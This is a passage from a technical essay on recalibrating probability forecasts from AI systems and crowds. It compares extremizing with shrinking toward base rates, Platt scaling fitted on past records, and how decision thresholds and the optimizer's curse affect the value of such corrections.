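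The second correction requires knowing that the crowd started at 70%, which can't be worked out from the forecasts alone. Peker and Wilkening solve this by asking each person for their own probability and their guess of the average probability that the others will give. A forecaster who says 90% thinks there is a 90% chance that the average is 76% and a 10% chance that it is 56%, so their best guess is 74%. A forecaster who says 40% should guess 64%. Anyone who has moved away from 70% expects the others' average to fall between 70% and their own forecast, while someone still at 70% expects it to match their own.

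The first step of the method is to fit a straight line to the pairs of numbers:

guess of the average = b₀ + b₁ × own forecast

Here b₀ is 0.56 and b₁ is 0.2, so the guess equals the forecast at b₀/(1 − b₁) = 0.56/0.8 = 70%. The second step extremizes the average away from this 70% estimate. The calculation assumes the evidence is equally strong in both directions, so that the average moves the same fraction of the way toward 100% when the statement is true as toward 0% when it is false.

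Peker and Wilkening tried this on 910 tasks, each answered by 79 to 98 people. Most of the tasks were simple scientific statements, and the rest were about state capitals, the prices of artworks and the National Football League. The average forecast was above 50% for 263 of the 473 false statements. The table shows how many averages each anchor moved in the right direction:

| Anchor | True statements (437) | False statements (473) | All (910) |
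|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 416 | 210 | 626 |
| Estimated starting point | 270 | 433 | 703 |

The estimated starting point was right 77% of the time, compared with 69% for a starting point of 50%. All of the improvement came from false statements. It did much worse on true ones and moved 167 of them toward 0%, because most of its estimates were well above 50% and many true statements had averages below those estimates. The corrected probabilities were still better calibrated than the ones extremized from 50%, which overstated how likely statements were to be true.

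These questions are about existing facts, and people share misconceptions about them that may have no equivalent in forecasts of the future. But several studies found that language models share a bias of this kind, giving Yes too high a probability. The method would still be hard to use on them. A developer could ask each run to guess the average of the other runs, but fitting a line requires forecasts that differ, and ten runs of one model usually agree closely.

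### What the √3 guarantee covers

The pooling theory that Alur and colleagues cite for their slope of √3 also uses the prior as its anchor. Neyman and Roughgarden prove their guarantee for someone who knows the prior and moves the plain average of the forecasts away from it. With a prior of 10% and an average of 30%, their formula gives 10% + 1.73 × 20 points, or 45%. Alur and colleagues' correction uses the same √3 but lowers the 30% average to 19%.

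The guarantee doesn't carry over to probabilities in general either. With a prior of 10% and an average of 70%, the formula gives 114%. Neyman notes in his thesis that the method can produce results outside 0 to 1, and he leaves open which method would be reliable for probabilities. His first guess is a form of pooling on a logarithmic scale, which Alur and colleagues' correction also uses, but he doesn't prove a guarantee for it. The factor would also be about 1.62 instead of √3 for a group of ten.

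The theory helps little if the prior is unknown. An average of 60% should go up if the forecasters started at 50% and down if they started at 70%, but the forecasts look the same in both cases. Extremizing from 50% therefore assumes that the forecasters started at 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden show that, with a large group, no method that ignores the prior can improve on the plain average's guarantee by more than about 7%.

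That claim is reasonable for some questions, such as whether a stock will rise tomorrow. For most others, only hedging and measured results can justify the 50% anchor. The results were good for o3, but Platt scaling worsened the Brier score of Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecaster by 1.7%.

Its forecasts also became less consistent with each other. Yuan and colleagues checked sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. Platt scaling made violations of this rule 28% larger. For example, suppose five candidates are equally likely to win an election and a model correctly gives each of them 20%. Extremizing away from 50% with a slope of √3 lowers each forecast to 8.3%, and the five then add up to 42%. With an anchor of 20%, the natural starting point for five candidates, the forecasts stay at 20%.

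Still, the 50% anchor has one advantage: it treats a question and its opposite the same way, so using it requires no knowledge of the subject. A 10% anchor for "Will the bill pass?" has to become a 90% anchor for "Will the bill fail?", so a developer who applies a single anchor other than 50% to a whole benchmark is relying on how the question writers tend to phrase things. Yuan and colleagues also tried James–Stein shrinkage, a statistical method that pulls related estimates toward their common average. It gave each group of questions its own anchor and improved the Brier score by 0.9%.

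### Which past events count

Anyone who prefers the base rate has to specify a reference class, the set of past events used to calculate the rate. Each event fits many reference classes, and their rates can be very different.

One of Murphy's test questions shows the difficulty. In January 2025, President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America. The question, from a Metaculus tournament that spring, was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before July 1. Murphy's system made five forecasts, which averaged 57%. The website didn't make the change in time.

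In one run, the model came across two reference classes. It first searched for the history of such renamings, noted that they usually fail and that the base rate was under 1%, and lowered its forecast to 5%. It then found that the executive order was already in force and that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised its forecast to 65%. Before submitting, it worked out that WorldAtlas used static map images, which someone has to edit by hand, reasoned that such sites take one to three years to update, and lowered its final forecast to 28%. The other four runs missed the point about static maps.

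Both classes, the first about renamings and the second about websites, are defensible. Taken literally, "one to three years" rules out a change by July, about five months after the order. If we treat it as an average waiting time, with an update equally likely at any moment, the chance of an update within those five months is 36% for an average of one year, 20% for two years and 14% for three. So even after choosing a class, a forecaster can get different rates depending on how they turn a rough fact into a probability.

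The table shows what happens to the average forecast of 57% with a rate of 1% for renamings, 20% for websites, or the 50% anchor:

| Anchor | Halfway to the anchor | Slope √3 away from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 62% |
| 20% (static websites) | 37% | 82% |
| 1% (renamings) | 10% | 98% |

Shrinking gives 37% with one class and 10% with the other, a difference that could easily change someone's decision about whether to act on the forecast. Extremizing from the base rate gives 82% and 98%, respectively. The extremized forecast is higher when the base rate is lower because a forecast of 57% then implies that the forecasters found more evidence.

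The choice of reference class matters less when the slope is closer to 1. In log odds, changing the anchor moves the corrected forecast by (1 − slope) times the distance between the two anchors. The odds at 20% are about 25 times the odds at 1%, so switching the anchor from 1% to 20% multiplies the corrected odds by 5 (the square root of 25) if the slope is 0.5, but by only 1.4 if the slope is 0.9. Someone who is unsure about the reference class therefore has a reason to shrink less, or at least to run the correction with each plausible class and see whether the decision changes.

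The website class is better in this example because the question was whether one company would edit its maps. Renamings usually fail because nobody in authority adopts them, and that obstacle was already gone. The No outcome doesn't show which class is better, since both made No more likely than Yes.

A class that fits the case closely usually has few members, though. Suppose none of five similar websites updated its maps in time. Laplace's rule then gives the next one a 14% chance (1/7). If none of 200 had done so, it would give 0.5%. Part of the difference between the estimates from a narrow class and a broad one is therefore due to sample size.

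AI systems also have trouble settling on a base rate. In Alur and colleagues' system, a supervising model searches for information to resolve differences among ten runs, and they give a disagreement over the correct base rate as an example.

### Using the base rate twice

Most AI forecasters look for a base rate before anyone corrects their forecasts, and many prompts tell them to start from one. Pulling the forecast toward the base rate afterward may seem to count the base rate twice.

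Shrinking a forecast toward the base rate doesn't count the base rate twice if the model used it properly. Suppose the base rate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the model finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 21. Its forecast is then 70%. Moving this halfway to the base rate in log odds gives 34%, the same forecast the model would have made if its evidence had multiplied the odds by √21, or about 4.6. The correction discounts the evidence and leaves the weight of the base rate unchanged. Counting the base rate twice would mean multiplying the odds by 1/9 again, which gives 21%.

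The useful question is whether the model gives its evidence too much weight, and Murphy tested a version of it directly. Murphy had a model rate how well the results of each search fitted Yes and how well they fitted No, rather than state a new probability each time, and added up the ratings in log odds with Bayes' rule. Several searches often turn up the same news, so the sum can count one piece of evidence many times. Murphy therefore multiplied the sum by a factor that could be less than 1, which is the same as shrinking toward the starting forecast. That forecast was the market price where there was one and 50% otherwise. The best version used a factor of 0.35, which gave the evidence about a third of its original weight.

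Murphy chose that factor using the same 80 questions it was scored on, so the exact value is uncertain. The ordinary system, in which the model weighs the evidence in words and states a probability, did better than the explicit calculation (a Brier Index of 70.4 against 65.7). When Murphy fitted how far to shrink that system's combined forecasts toward 50%, the best amount was zero. Giving the system the base rate for each type of question made almost no difference, because it found better data by searching.

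Some evidence suggests that models give new information too little weight. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) cites a finding that they update "conservatively and inconsistently". It also notes that the usual measure of updating depends partly on the accuracy of the first forecast, so a model that barely updates may have started close to the right answer. If models really are conservative, pulling their forecasts back toward the starting point would make the problem worse.

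A model may also look up a base rate without using it. In the WorldAtlas run, the model noted a base rate of under 1% at its first step, but its forecast was 65% by the second.

A developer with enough past questions can let the outcomes decide, by giving the forecast and the base rate separate weights:

logit p′ = a × logit p + c × logit p₀

The fitted weights show which mistake the forecaster makes:

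| Weight on the forecast (a) | Weight on the base rate (c) | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The forecast needs no correction |
| 1 | 1 | The forecaster ignored the base rate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The forecaster used the base rate but gave the evidence twice the weight it deserved |
| 1.73 | 0 | The forecaster hedged toward 50% |
| 1.73 | −0.73 | The forecast is an average that leaves out some of the group's evidence |

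The second row describes the people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment who gave Dick a 50% chance of being an engineer, whether 30% or 70% of the group were engineers. Adding the base rate in full gives the correct answers of 30% and 70%. Moving their forecasts halfway to the base rate gives 40% and 60%, about half the correction needed.

To fit the two weights, a developer needs a base rate for each question and has to choose the reference class for that rate before knowing how the question resolved. A developer who chooses it afterward will tend to pick a class that makes the outcome look likely, and the fit will then give the base rate too much weight.

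## Does a correction fitted on past questions hold for new ones?

Fitting the correction to past outcomes is a natural way to choose between extremizing and shrinking. o3's forecasts on ForecastBench needed a slope well above 1 and InfoDelphi's needed one well below 1, so neither can be the default. A developer collects a forecaster's past forecasts, waits for the questions to resolve, fits a slope and a constant, and applies them to the next forecast, whether that extremizes or shrinks it.

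A correction fitted on past questions holds for new ones if the record is large enough to estimate the slope accurately, and if the forecaster and the questions stay much the same. The first condition is easier to meet.

### How large a record needs to be

Suppose a forecaster is already calibrated, so the right slope is 1. A slope fitted to its past forecasts will still miss 1 by chance, with a standard error of about

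standard error = 1 / √(n × average of x² p(1 − p))

Here n is the number of independent past questions, p is the forecast on each, and x is its log odds. Forecasts of 50% contribute nothing to the estimate of the slope, because changing the slope doesn't change them, and forecasts near 90% contribute the most.

The table applies this to forecasts spread evenly over 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The last two columns show how much, on average, the fitting error worsens the Brier score on new questions.

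| Past questions | Standard error of the slope | Cost of fitting only a slope | Cost of fitting a slope and a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.0028 | 0.0068 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.0014 | 0.0034 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

Extremizing improved o3's score by 0.0064. With 50 past questions, a calibrated forecaster would lose about that much by fitting a correction it didn't need, which is a good reason to use a fixed slope or no correction when the record is short. With 500 questions the loss is negligible. But real records contain less information than their length suggests, because many questions depend on the same event, such as ten questions that all depend on one election.

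A fitted correction can also work on questions from a different source. InfoDelphi's shrinking rule, tuned on Polymarket questions, worked on FutureX too. But both tests used the same model, prompt and kind of documents.

### Bridgewater's reversal

The clearest example of a correction that did not last comes from the researchers who had made the best case for it. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues, a team from Bridgewater and MIT that included Alur, tried the slope of √3 again on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. They used 243 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets, all released between May and July 2026, and gave the two groups equal weight in the score. The table shows what they tried.

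| Change to GPT-5.1's forecasts | Brier score | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1517 | |
| Slope of √3 | 0.1542 | 1.7% worse |
| Shrinking toward the average of related questions | 0.1503 | 0.9% better |
| The same, allowing for how noisy each question is | 0.1492 | 1.6% better |
| The same, in log odds | 0.1552 | 2.3% worse |
| Shrinking toward zero | 0.1498 | 1.2% better |
| Averaging ten runs | 0.1417 | 6.6% better |
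| A trained model that reads the reasoning | 0.1375 | 9.3% better |

They report no significance test of the slope against the uncorrected forecasts, and the loss of 0.0025 is small. If GPT-5.1's forecasts were spread evenly from 10% to 90%, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.0027. So the result is weak evidence that √3 makes GPT-5.1's forecasts worse, but much better evidence that it doesn't help them as much as it helped o3's. A 5.6% gain like o3's would have improved the score by 0.0085, which is about four standard errors from the measured loss.

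A slope of √3 overshoots for GPT-5.1, but that doesn't show the model is overconfident. It may still hedge slightly. On the same evenly spread forecasts, that slope would worsen a perfectly calibrated forecaster's score by about 0.008. GPT-5.1's score worsened by only 0.0025, which is what we would expect if its best slope were about 1.2, enough to turn 60% into 62% and 90% into 93%.

To test shrinking, Yuan and colleagues had another model write variants of each question, such as its opposite and versions with a higher or lower threshold, for an average of about seven questions per group. They moved each forecast toward its group's average, and moved it further when repeated runs disagreed. That average is an odd anchor because a question and its opposite always average 50%, and the other members depend on which variants the model happened to write. Unlike InfoDelphi, none of their shrinking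 methods pulled forecasts toward a base rate, so the small gains are weak evidence about whether doing that would help GPT-5.1.

Averaging did far more because much of GPT-5.1's error was random. Its forecasts for a question and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in single runs the sum was typically off by about 22 points. Averaging ten runs cut this to about 11 points, while applying the slope of √3 raised it to 27. Shrinking can only discount this noise, and extremizing amplifies it.

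### Why the best slope might have changed

Several things differed between the 2025 and 2026 tests, and the researchers did not vary them one at a time.

The number of runs is the easiest to assess. Alur and colleagues corrected the average of ten runs, while Yuan and colleagues corrected a single run, which is noisier and so needs a smaller slope. The gain from averaging implies a variance between runs of about 0.011. If the forecasts vary between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, as assumed earlier for o3, the noise formula gives a slope of 0.89 for one run and 0.99 for ten. Using single runs therefore lowers the best slope by about a tenth, which would still leave o3's best slope of 2.27 above √3.

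The questions were probably harder. Even with ten runs, GPT-5.1 scored 0.142, compared with 0.114 for o3 on the 2025 questions, and the newer model is unlikely to have just been a worse forecaster. ForecastBench's datasets include questions on whether a share price will rise, and Murphy found that every system he compared did no better than chance on these. When an outcome is almost unpredictable, a forecast of 65% is usually too high. A question set with more questions like this has a lower best slope, even if the model behaves in the same way.

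Leaked answers in the search results could have made o3's best slope too large, but probably not by much, because Alur and colleagues found few leaks.

Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that its score would penalize overconfidence. That warning should have tended to make the model hedge more, which would make extremizing more useful.

That leaves the model as the most likely main cause, along with the question mix. Murphy's preliminary tests provide some independent support. Platt scaling raised the Brier Index of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, by 1.48 points when it didn't see market prices and by 0.72 points when it did. A rise from 70 to 71.5 on that index is a fall in the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.081, so the larger gain was about the size of o3's. Murphy found no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A clean test of the reversal would run o3 and GPT-5.1 on the same questions with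 the same search tool.

If the slope depends on the model, a developer's record of past forecasts becomes much less useful with each upgrade. Testing the new model on old questions can't easily replace that record, because the model may have learned the answers in training. The questions in the 2026 test came out six to eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and by then developers were using newer models.

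### A correction that reads the reasoning

The trained model in the last row of the table was also fitted to past questions, and its gain lasted on new ones. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, on ForecastBench questions that had resolved before March 2026 and tested it only on questions released from May onward. The model takes the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and outputs a new probability for each question.

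Its training gave about equal weight to three aims: a good Brier score, consistency between related forecasts, and staying close to the original forecasts. The last aim discourages large changes made without a good reason. The improvement over the uncorrected forecasts averaged 9.3% over three training runs and was statistically significant (p = 0.0012).

Most of the gain came from the reasoning. When the researchers removed it and left only the questions and the probabilities, the improvement fell to 2.7%. Platt scaling uses only the probability, so it adjusts every 70% forecast the same way. The trained model can raise a 70% forecast based on a signed contract and lower one guessed from a headline.

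However, the 9.3% wasn't significantly better than the 6.6% from averaging ten runs (p = 0.21). A version that read ten runs on the same question instead of the related questions improved the score by 8.9%, so reading the related questions wasn't essential for accuracy either. The trained model's clearest advantage over averaging is that its forecasts contradict each other less. Both methods require the original forecaster to do seven to ten times as much work as a slope does.

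### Separate corrections for separate sources

If the best correction depends on the kind of question, a developer could fit one for each kind, but each would then be fitted on far fewer past questions.

Murphy addressed this with hierarchical Platt scaling, which fits one slope and one constant to all the questions and adds an offset for each source:

logit p′ = a × logit p + b + offset for the source

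The fit penalizes the square of each offset, so an offset moves far from zero only if the source's record strongly supports it. Murphy's two sets of ForecastBench questions show why he needed the penalty. Each set had ten Metaculus questions. One resolved Yes in the first set, and two did in the second, two weeks later. That one extra Yes raised the rate from 10% to 20%, a change of 0.81 in log odds. Without the penalty, an offset would mostly follow chance differences like this one.

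For Kimi K2.5, the offsets improved the Brier Index by about 0.3 points more than ordinary Platt scaling alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they gave no clear overall gain, even though the test favored them. Murphy corrected each forecast with a fit to all the others, which could include forecasts of the same question for a different date. The fit could therefore use a question's outcome after 30 days, which is evidence about its outcome after 90 days, to correct the 90-day forecast.

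The offsets may also be the wrong correction. Murphy says, for example, that the system tends to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. An offset moves every forecast from a source in the same direction, so it can correct a tendency to overpredict Yes. But correcting overconfidence on both sides of 50% requires a lower slope for that source, which this method doesn't allow.

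Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, let all the fitted numbers differ by source. Their numbers are weights rather than slopes. Each question already has an outside forecast, from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and the weights determine how far to move it toward the forecasts of four open language models. They fit one set of weights to all past questions and another to past questions from the same source, and then mix the two:

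weights used = (1 − α) × overall weights + α × source's own weights, where α = n / (n + 50)

Here n is the number of resolved questions from that source. A source with no resolved questions gets the overall weights, one with 50 gets an even mix of the overall weights and its own, and one with 450 gets a mix that is 90% its own weights.

The same rule could be used for slopes. Suppose the overall slope is 1.3 and the slope fitted to one source is 0.6. If that source has 25 resolved questions, the rule gives a slope of 1.07, which hardly changes a forecast. With 450, it gives 0.67. The choice of 50 can be roughly justified for evenly spread forecasts, where the variance of a fitted slope is about 4.8/n. Giving the source's own slope a weight of n/(n + 50) is then best if the true slopes of different sources vary with a standard deviation of about 0.31. A developer who expects the sources to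 differ more should use a number smaller than 50.

Tiwari and colleagues tested their method in chronological order. For each question, they used only outcomes already known when the forecast was due, and they left the outside forecast unchanged until 150 questions had resolved. After mixing the weights, they recalibrated the result in the same way. On 4,974 questions, this improved the Brier score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%) compared with recalibrating the outside forecast alone.

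Fitting by source improved the score by 0.0011 over a single set of weights, less than half of the total gain of 0.0025. Four more flexible methods, including one based on decision trees, did not do significantly better than the simple rule. On 1,173 later questions that the researchers had set aside, the total gain was 0.0023, with a confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049. The gain seems to have stayed about the same size, but the later set was too small to confirm this.

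The weights also depended on how many people had contributed to the outside forecast. The language models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A weight fitted to small markets would give the models too much influence in large ones. The models answered without searching the web, so a system that does its own research should perhaps get more weight in both.

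### What Metaculus gained by recalibrating bots

In May 2026, Metaculus published *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses of its bot tournaments and other work. It recommends Platt scaling and rates the evidence for it as strong. Platt scaling fitted to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025 improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions (p = 0.0005) and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

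A gain of 0.016 is two and a half times what extremizing gained for o3. The synthesis doesn't give the correction's slope or constant, so it doesn't show whether the bots had been too cautious or too confident. If a correction leaves forecasts calibrated, the improvement in the Brier score equals the average squared change in the forecasts. An improvement of 0.016 therefore means that the forecasts typically moved by almost 13 points. A slope of √3 never moves a forecast by more than about 12 points, so the bots' correction must have been stronger than that.

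The table shows three corrections that would each give a gain of 0.016 on forecasts spread evenly from 10% to 90%.

| Correction | 20% becomes | 50% becomes | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of 2.2 (extremizing) | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Slope of 0.43 (shrinking) | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| Constant of −0.67, slope of 1 | 11% | 34% | 67% |

Other evidence supports a correction that lowers most forecasts, like the one in the last row. Language models tend to overpredict Yes, and most of the tournament questions resolve No. Only 22% of the 113 questions Murphy used from the second-quarter tournament resolved Yes. A bot whose forecasts on them averaged 35% would improve a lot with a negative constant, whatever the right slope was.

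The bots may also have been too confident at the ends of the scale. In a survey of people who built bots for the fall 2025 tournament, 47% of the top 15 winners limited how high or low their forecasts could go, compared with 29% of the lower half of the winners. Such limits shrink only the most extreme forecasts. Among the winners, this practice was the one most closely associated with a higher score (a correlation of 0.48), but that may just be because careful developers tend to set limits. Tournament scoring also penalizes confident mistakes severely, so a limit can improve the score even of a forecaster who is calibrated on average.

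As further support, the synthesis cites Phan and colleagues' gain from Platt scaling and notes that Alur and colleagues' system uses the method as its final step. But Alur and colleagues' correction extremized the forecasts, so applying it to bots that overpredict Yes would raise many of the forecasts that most need lowering.

### When the worse forecast has the better record

Even with the same model and the same kind of questions, a short record of past forecasts can favor the wrong correction. This is most likely for forecasts near 0% or 100%.

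Suppose events given 90% really do happen 90% of the time, and someone extremizes those forecasts to 95%. When the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.01 to 0.0025. When it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.81 to 0.9025. So the extremized forecast does better on nine questions out of ten, but its rare losses are more than twelve times as large as its gains:

0.9 × 0.0075 − 0.1 × 0.0925 = −0.0025

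On average the correction worsens the score by 0.0025, the square of the five-point change. Someone checking the questions one at a time will see a long run of small improvements and then one large loss, which is easy to dismiss as bad luck.

The problem takes many questions to show up in the average. The extremized forecasts are ahead whenever more than 92.5% of the events happen. The chance of this is 35% after 10 questions, 25% after 50, and 21% after 100.

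We can work out how many questions it takes to be reasonably sure. The difference in score between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.03 per question, so over n questions the standard error of its average is 0.03/√n. The loss of 0.0025 is two standard errors when √n is 24, or n is 576. The general rule, for a correct probability p and a forecast that is off by d, is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

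The 576 questions have to be independent, and the forecast on each has to have been 90%. If a tenth of a forecaster's answers are near 90%, it takes 5,760 questions to collect them. Using the logarithmic score reduces the number needed at 90% only a little, from 576 to about 470. For the change from 60% to 67% that a slope of √3 makes, the rule gives about 780 questions.

In the earlier calculation, 500 questions were enough to fit a slope well because a slope uses every forecast at once and assumes that the same distortion applies across the whole scale. If that is true, forecasts of 30% and 70% help to correct the 90% ones. If the model is underconfident in the middle of the scale and overconfident at the top, the fit will be precise but wrong for forecasts near 90%, and there will be too few of these to reveal the error.

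In a statistical method called boldness-recalibration, the user sets a minimum for the probability that the forecasts are calibrated, given the record, for example 95%. The method then looks for the slope and constant that spread the forecasts out as far as possible without falling below that minimum. This suits someone who wants forecasts that separate likely from unlikely events as sharply as the record allows, but it favors extremizing when the record is ambiguous. If the record leaves both 90% and 95% acceptable as a corrected forecast, the method will choose 95%, while a user who wants the best expected Brier score should choose the probability that fits the record best.

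## Correcting the probability or changing the decision rule

Correcting a forecast is useful only if it leads to better decisions, and decisions depend on the stakes as well as the probability. On one view, a probability should be the forecaster's best estimate, with no safety margin, and all the caution should go into the rule for acting on it. On that view, shrinking or extremizing is justified only if it makes the estimate more accurate.

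The other view is that correcting the probability can't be fully separated from changing the decision rule. People tune their rules to the forecasts they get, pick the options with the highest forecasts, and discount advice before acting on it. Each habit affects which probability they should receive.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose that protecting against an event costs C and prevents a loss L. Someone who protects pays C whether or not the event happens. Someone who doesn't protect loses L with probability p, which is p × L on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or

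p > C/L

This ratio is the decision threshold. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies the rule to weather forecasts. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the user should act whenever the probability is above 10%. The loss includes human suffering as well as money. L covers only the loss that protection prevents, so if flood barriers cost $10,000 and would prevent $40,000 of a possible $100,000 in damage, the threshold is 25%, not 10%.

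The decision rule is already cautious when the potential loss is large. With a threshold of 10%, a homeowner protects against a flood that has a 15% chance, even though the flood probably won't come. Raising the forecast to 30% "to be safe" would count the size of the loss twice, because the threshold already reflects it.

Keeping the safety margin out of the forecast also lets people with different stakes use the same number. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies the rule to checking AI answers, where a review costs C and releasing a faulty answer costs L. If an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, a team with a C/L of 0.2 should review it and a team with a C/L of 0.4 should release it. The true probability gives the lowest expected cost at every ratio. Raising the forecast to 45% to protect the first team wouldn't change its decision, but it would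 make the second team do an unnecessary review.

### When a correction changes the decision

A correction changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the raw forecast and the corrected one. For example, a slope of √3 corrects a forecast of 60% to 67%. Someone with a threshold of 65% should then protect on the corrected forecast but not on the raw one. Someone with a threshold of 50% should protect under both forecasts, and someone with a threshold of 80% under neither.

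Even when correcting the forecast changes the decision, the benefit may be small. If the correct probability is 67% and the threshold for protecting is 65%, failing to protect costs 0.67 L on average and protecting costs 0.65 L, so the mistake costs an average of 2% of the loss L.

Shrinking or extremizing also never moves a forecast across its anchor, so extremizing away from 50% can't change a decision with a threshold of 50%, and shrinking toward a 10% base rate can't change one with a threshold of 10%. Tammet and colleagues simulated two forecasters with independent evidence, whose plain average is too close to 50%. They measured users' extra expense compared with someone who knew the outcomes in advance. At a threshold of 50%, the plain average and the correct pooled forecast did equally well. At 20%, the extra expense per question was 0.182 of the loss with the plain average and 0.165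 with the correct forecast.

### Better on average, worse at one threshold

The Brier score is twice the average extra cost, as a share of L, over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A correction can therefore improve the score by helping people with some thresholds while hurting people with others.

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to half of the questions, and those events happen 10% of the time. It gives 70% to the other half, and those events happen 80% of the time. A slope of √3 turns the 70% forecasts into 81%, which is nearly right, and the 10% forecasts into 2.2%, which is much too low. The Brier score improves from 0.130 to 0.128. The table shows the average cost per question, as a share of L:

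| Decision threshold | Raw forecasts | After slope √3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 75% | 0.450 | 0.425 |

Before the correction, the person with the 5% threshold took protective action every time. After it, they ignore half of the risks, and their costs go up by half.

Medical statisticians have raised a similar objection to the Brier score. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that it averages over thresholds no doctor would use. When deciding whether to do a lymph node biopsy, for example, the relevant thresholds might be 5%, 10% or 20%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) answer in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the average should cover only the plausible range, and they provide a version of the score that does this. Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, the correction in the table would be a mistake.

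Weather forecasters also check particular thresholds. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, points out that the Brier score ignores the rule people use to act on a forecast. It therefore also reports the forecasts' economic value at a range of cost-loss ratios, focusing on about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather. Alur and colleagues' gains from extremizing came mostly from the middle of the probability scale, so they are poor evidence that extremizing would help someone with a 5% threshold.

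Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF on whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day in the summer of 2014. One was a single high-resolution forecast, which either predicts an event or doesn't, much like a probability pushed to 0% or 100%. The other was an ensemble of many forecasts, which gives probabilities. For users with low or high cost-loss ratios, relying on the single forecast was worse than going by how often such rain usually falls. The ensemble was useful to a much wider range of users. The two differ in more than their confidence, so this isn't a clean test of extremizing, but it does show that false certainty harms users with low or high cost-loss ratios most.

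A developer can look for such problems by plotting the average loss at every decision threshold, before and after the correction. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) calls these plots Murphy diagrams. If the corrected forecasts have a lower average loss at every threshold, the correction helps everyone. If the lines cross, whether to use the correction depends on the threshold for the decision at hand.

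### Moving the threshold instead

Someone who knows that a forecaster is miscalibrated can move the decision threshold instead of correcting the forecasts. If the forecasts need a slope of √3, protecting when the corrected forecast is above 65% is the same as protecting when the raw forecast is above 59%. Flores and colleagues cite a proof that choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated forecaster amounts to recalibrating it. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* applies this idea to weather forecasts. Its method uses the forecasting system's record to find the best threshold for a given user, so the probabilities don't need to be calibrated.

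Moving the threshold has the advantage of not assuming that a single slope fits the whole scale. A hospital with a threshold of 10% can ignore miscalibration at 70%. But the hospital needs many past forecasts near its own threshold, and the adjusted threshold is no use to anyone with different stakes.

Changing the decision rule also becomes a problem if the forecasts change. Suppose a team has learned to act at 59%, and the developer then starts extremizing the forecasts without telling anyone. The team will act on corrected forecasts between 59% and 65%, when it should wait, because its rule applies the correction a second time.

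### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among many options creates a different problem, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose a company asks an AI system for the chance that each of ten drug candidates will succeed. Each has a 50% chance, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 57.7%, so the company will pick that candidate and overestimate its chance of success by about 7.7 points.

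Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. It doesn't require any bias in the individual estimates, because picking the highest estimate tends to pick an upward error. The expected error grows with the number of equally good options:

| Options compared | How much the winner's estimate overstates its chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
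| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 10.2 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |

The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the original figures, which showed the curse shrinking too quickly as the true values moved further apart. With three options whose true values differ by one standard deviation of the errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported. If the standard deviation is 5 points, that is 2.7 points. If the true values differ by three standard deviations, the curse almost disappears.

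The company could change its rule to require a higher estimate before it invests. But how much higher depends on how many candidates there were and how noisy the estimates are. The company may not know either of these, particularly if an AI system searched through a hundred options and reported only the best one, so it is easier to adjust the estimates.

Shrinking corrects for the upward error in the highest of several estimates. Suppose ten candidates' true chances vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors in their estimates have the same standard deviation. The highest estimate will average about 60.9%, and that candidate's true chance will average about 55.4%. Because the true chances and the errors vary equally, each estimate should move halfway to the group's average, which turns 60.9% into 55.4%. The shrunk number is the average true chance of all candidates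 that get such an estimate, so it already allows for upward errors, and picking the highest is no reason to lower it further. Extremizing the 60.9% with a slope of √3 would raise it to 68%.

Shrinking can also change which option ranks highest if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate's estimate is 60%, based on weak evidence that warrants a slope of 0.5, and another's is 57%, based on good evidence that warrants a slope of 0.9. After shrinking toward 50%, the first is at 55% and the second at 56.3%. Raising the threshold for both candidates couldn't change their order.

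In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one he co-wrote both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates from the data how much the options really differ and pulls each estimate toward the group accordingly.

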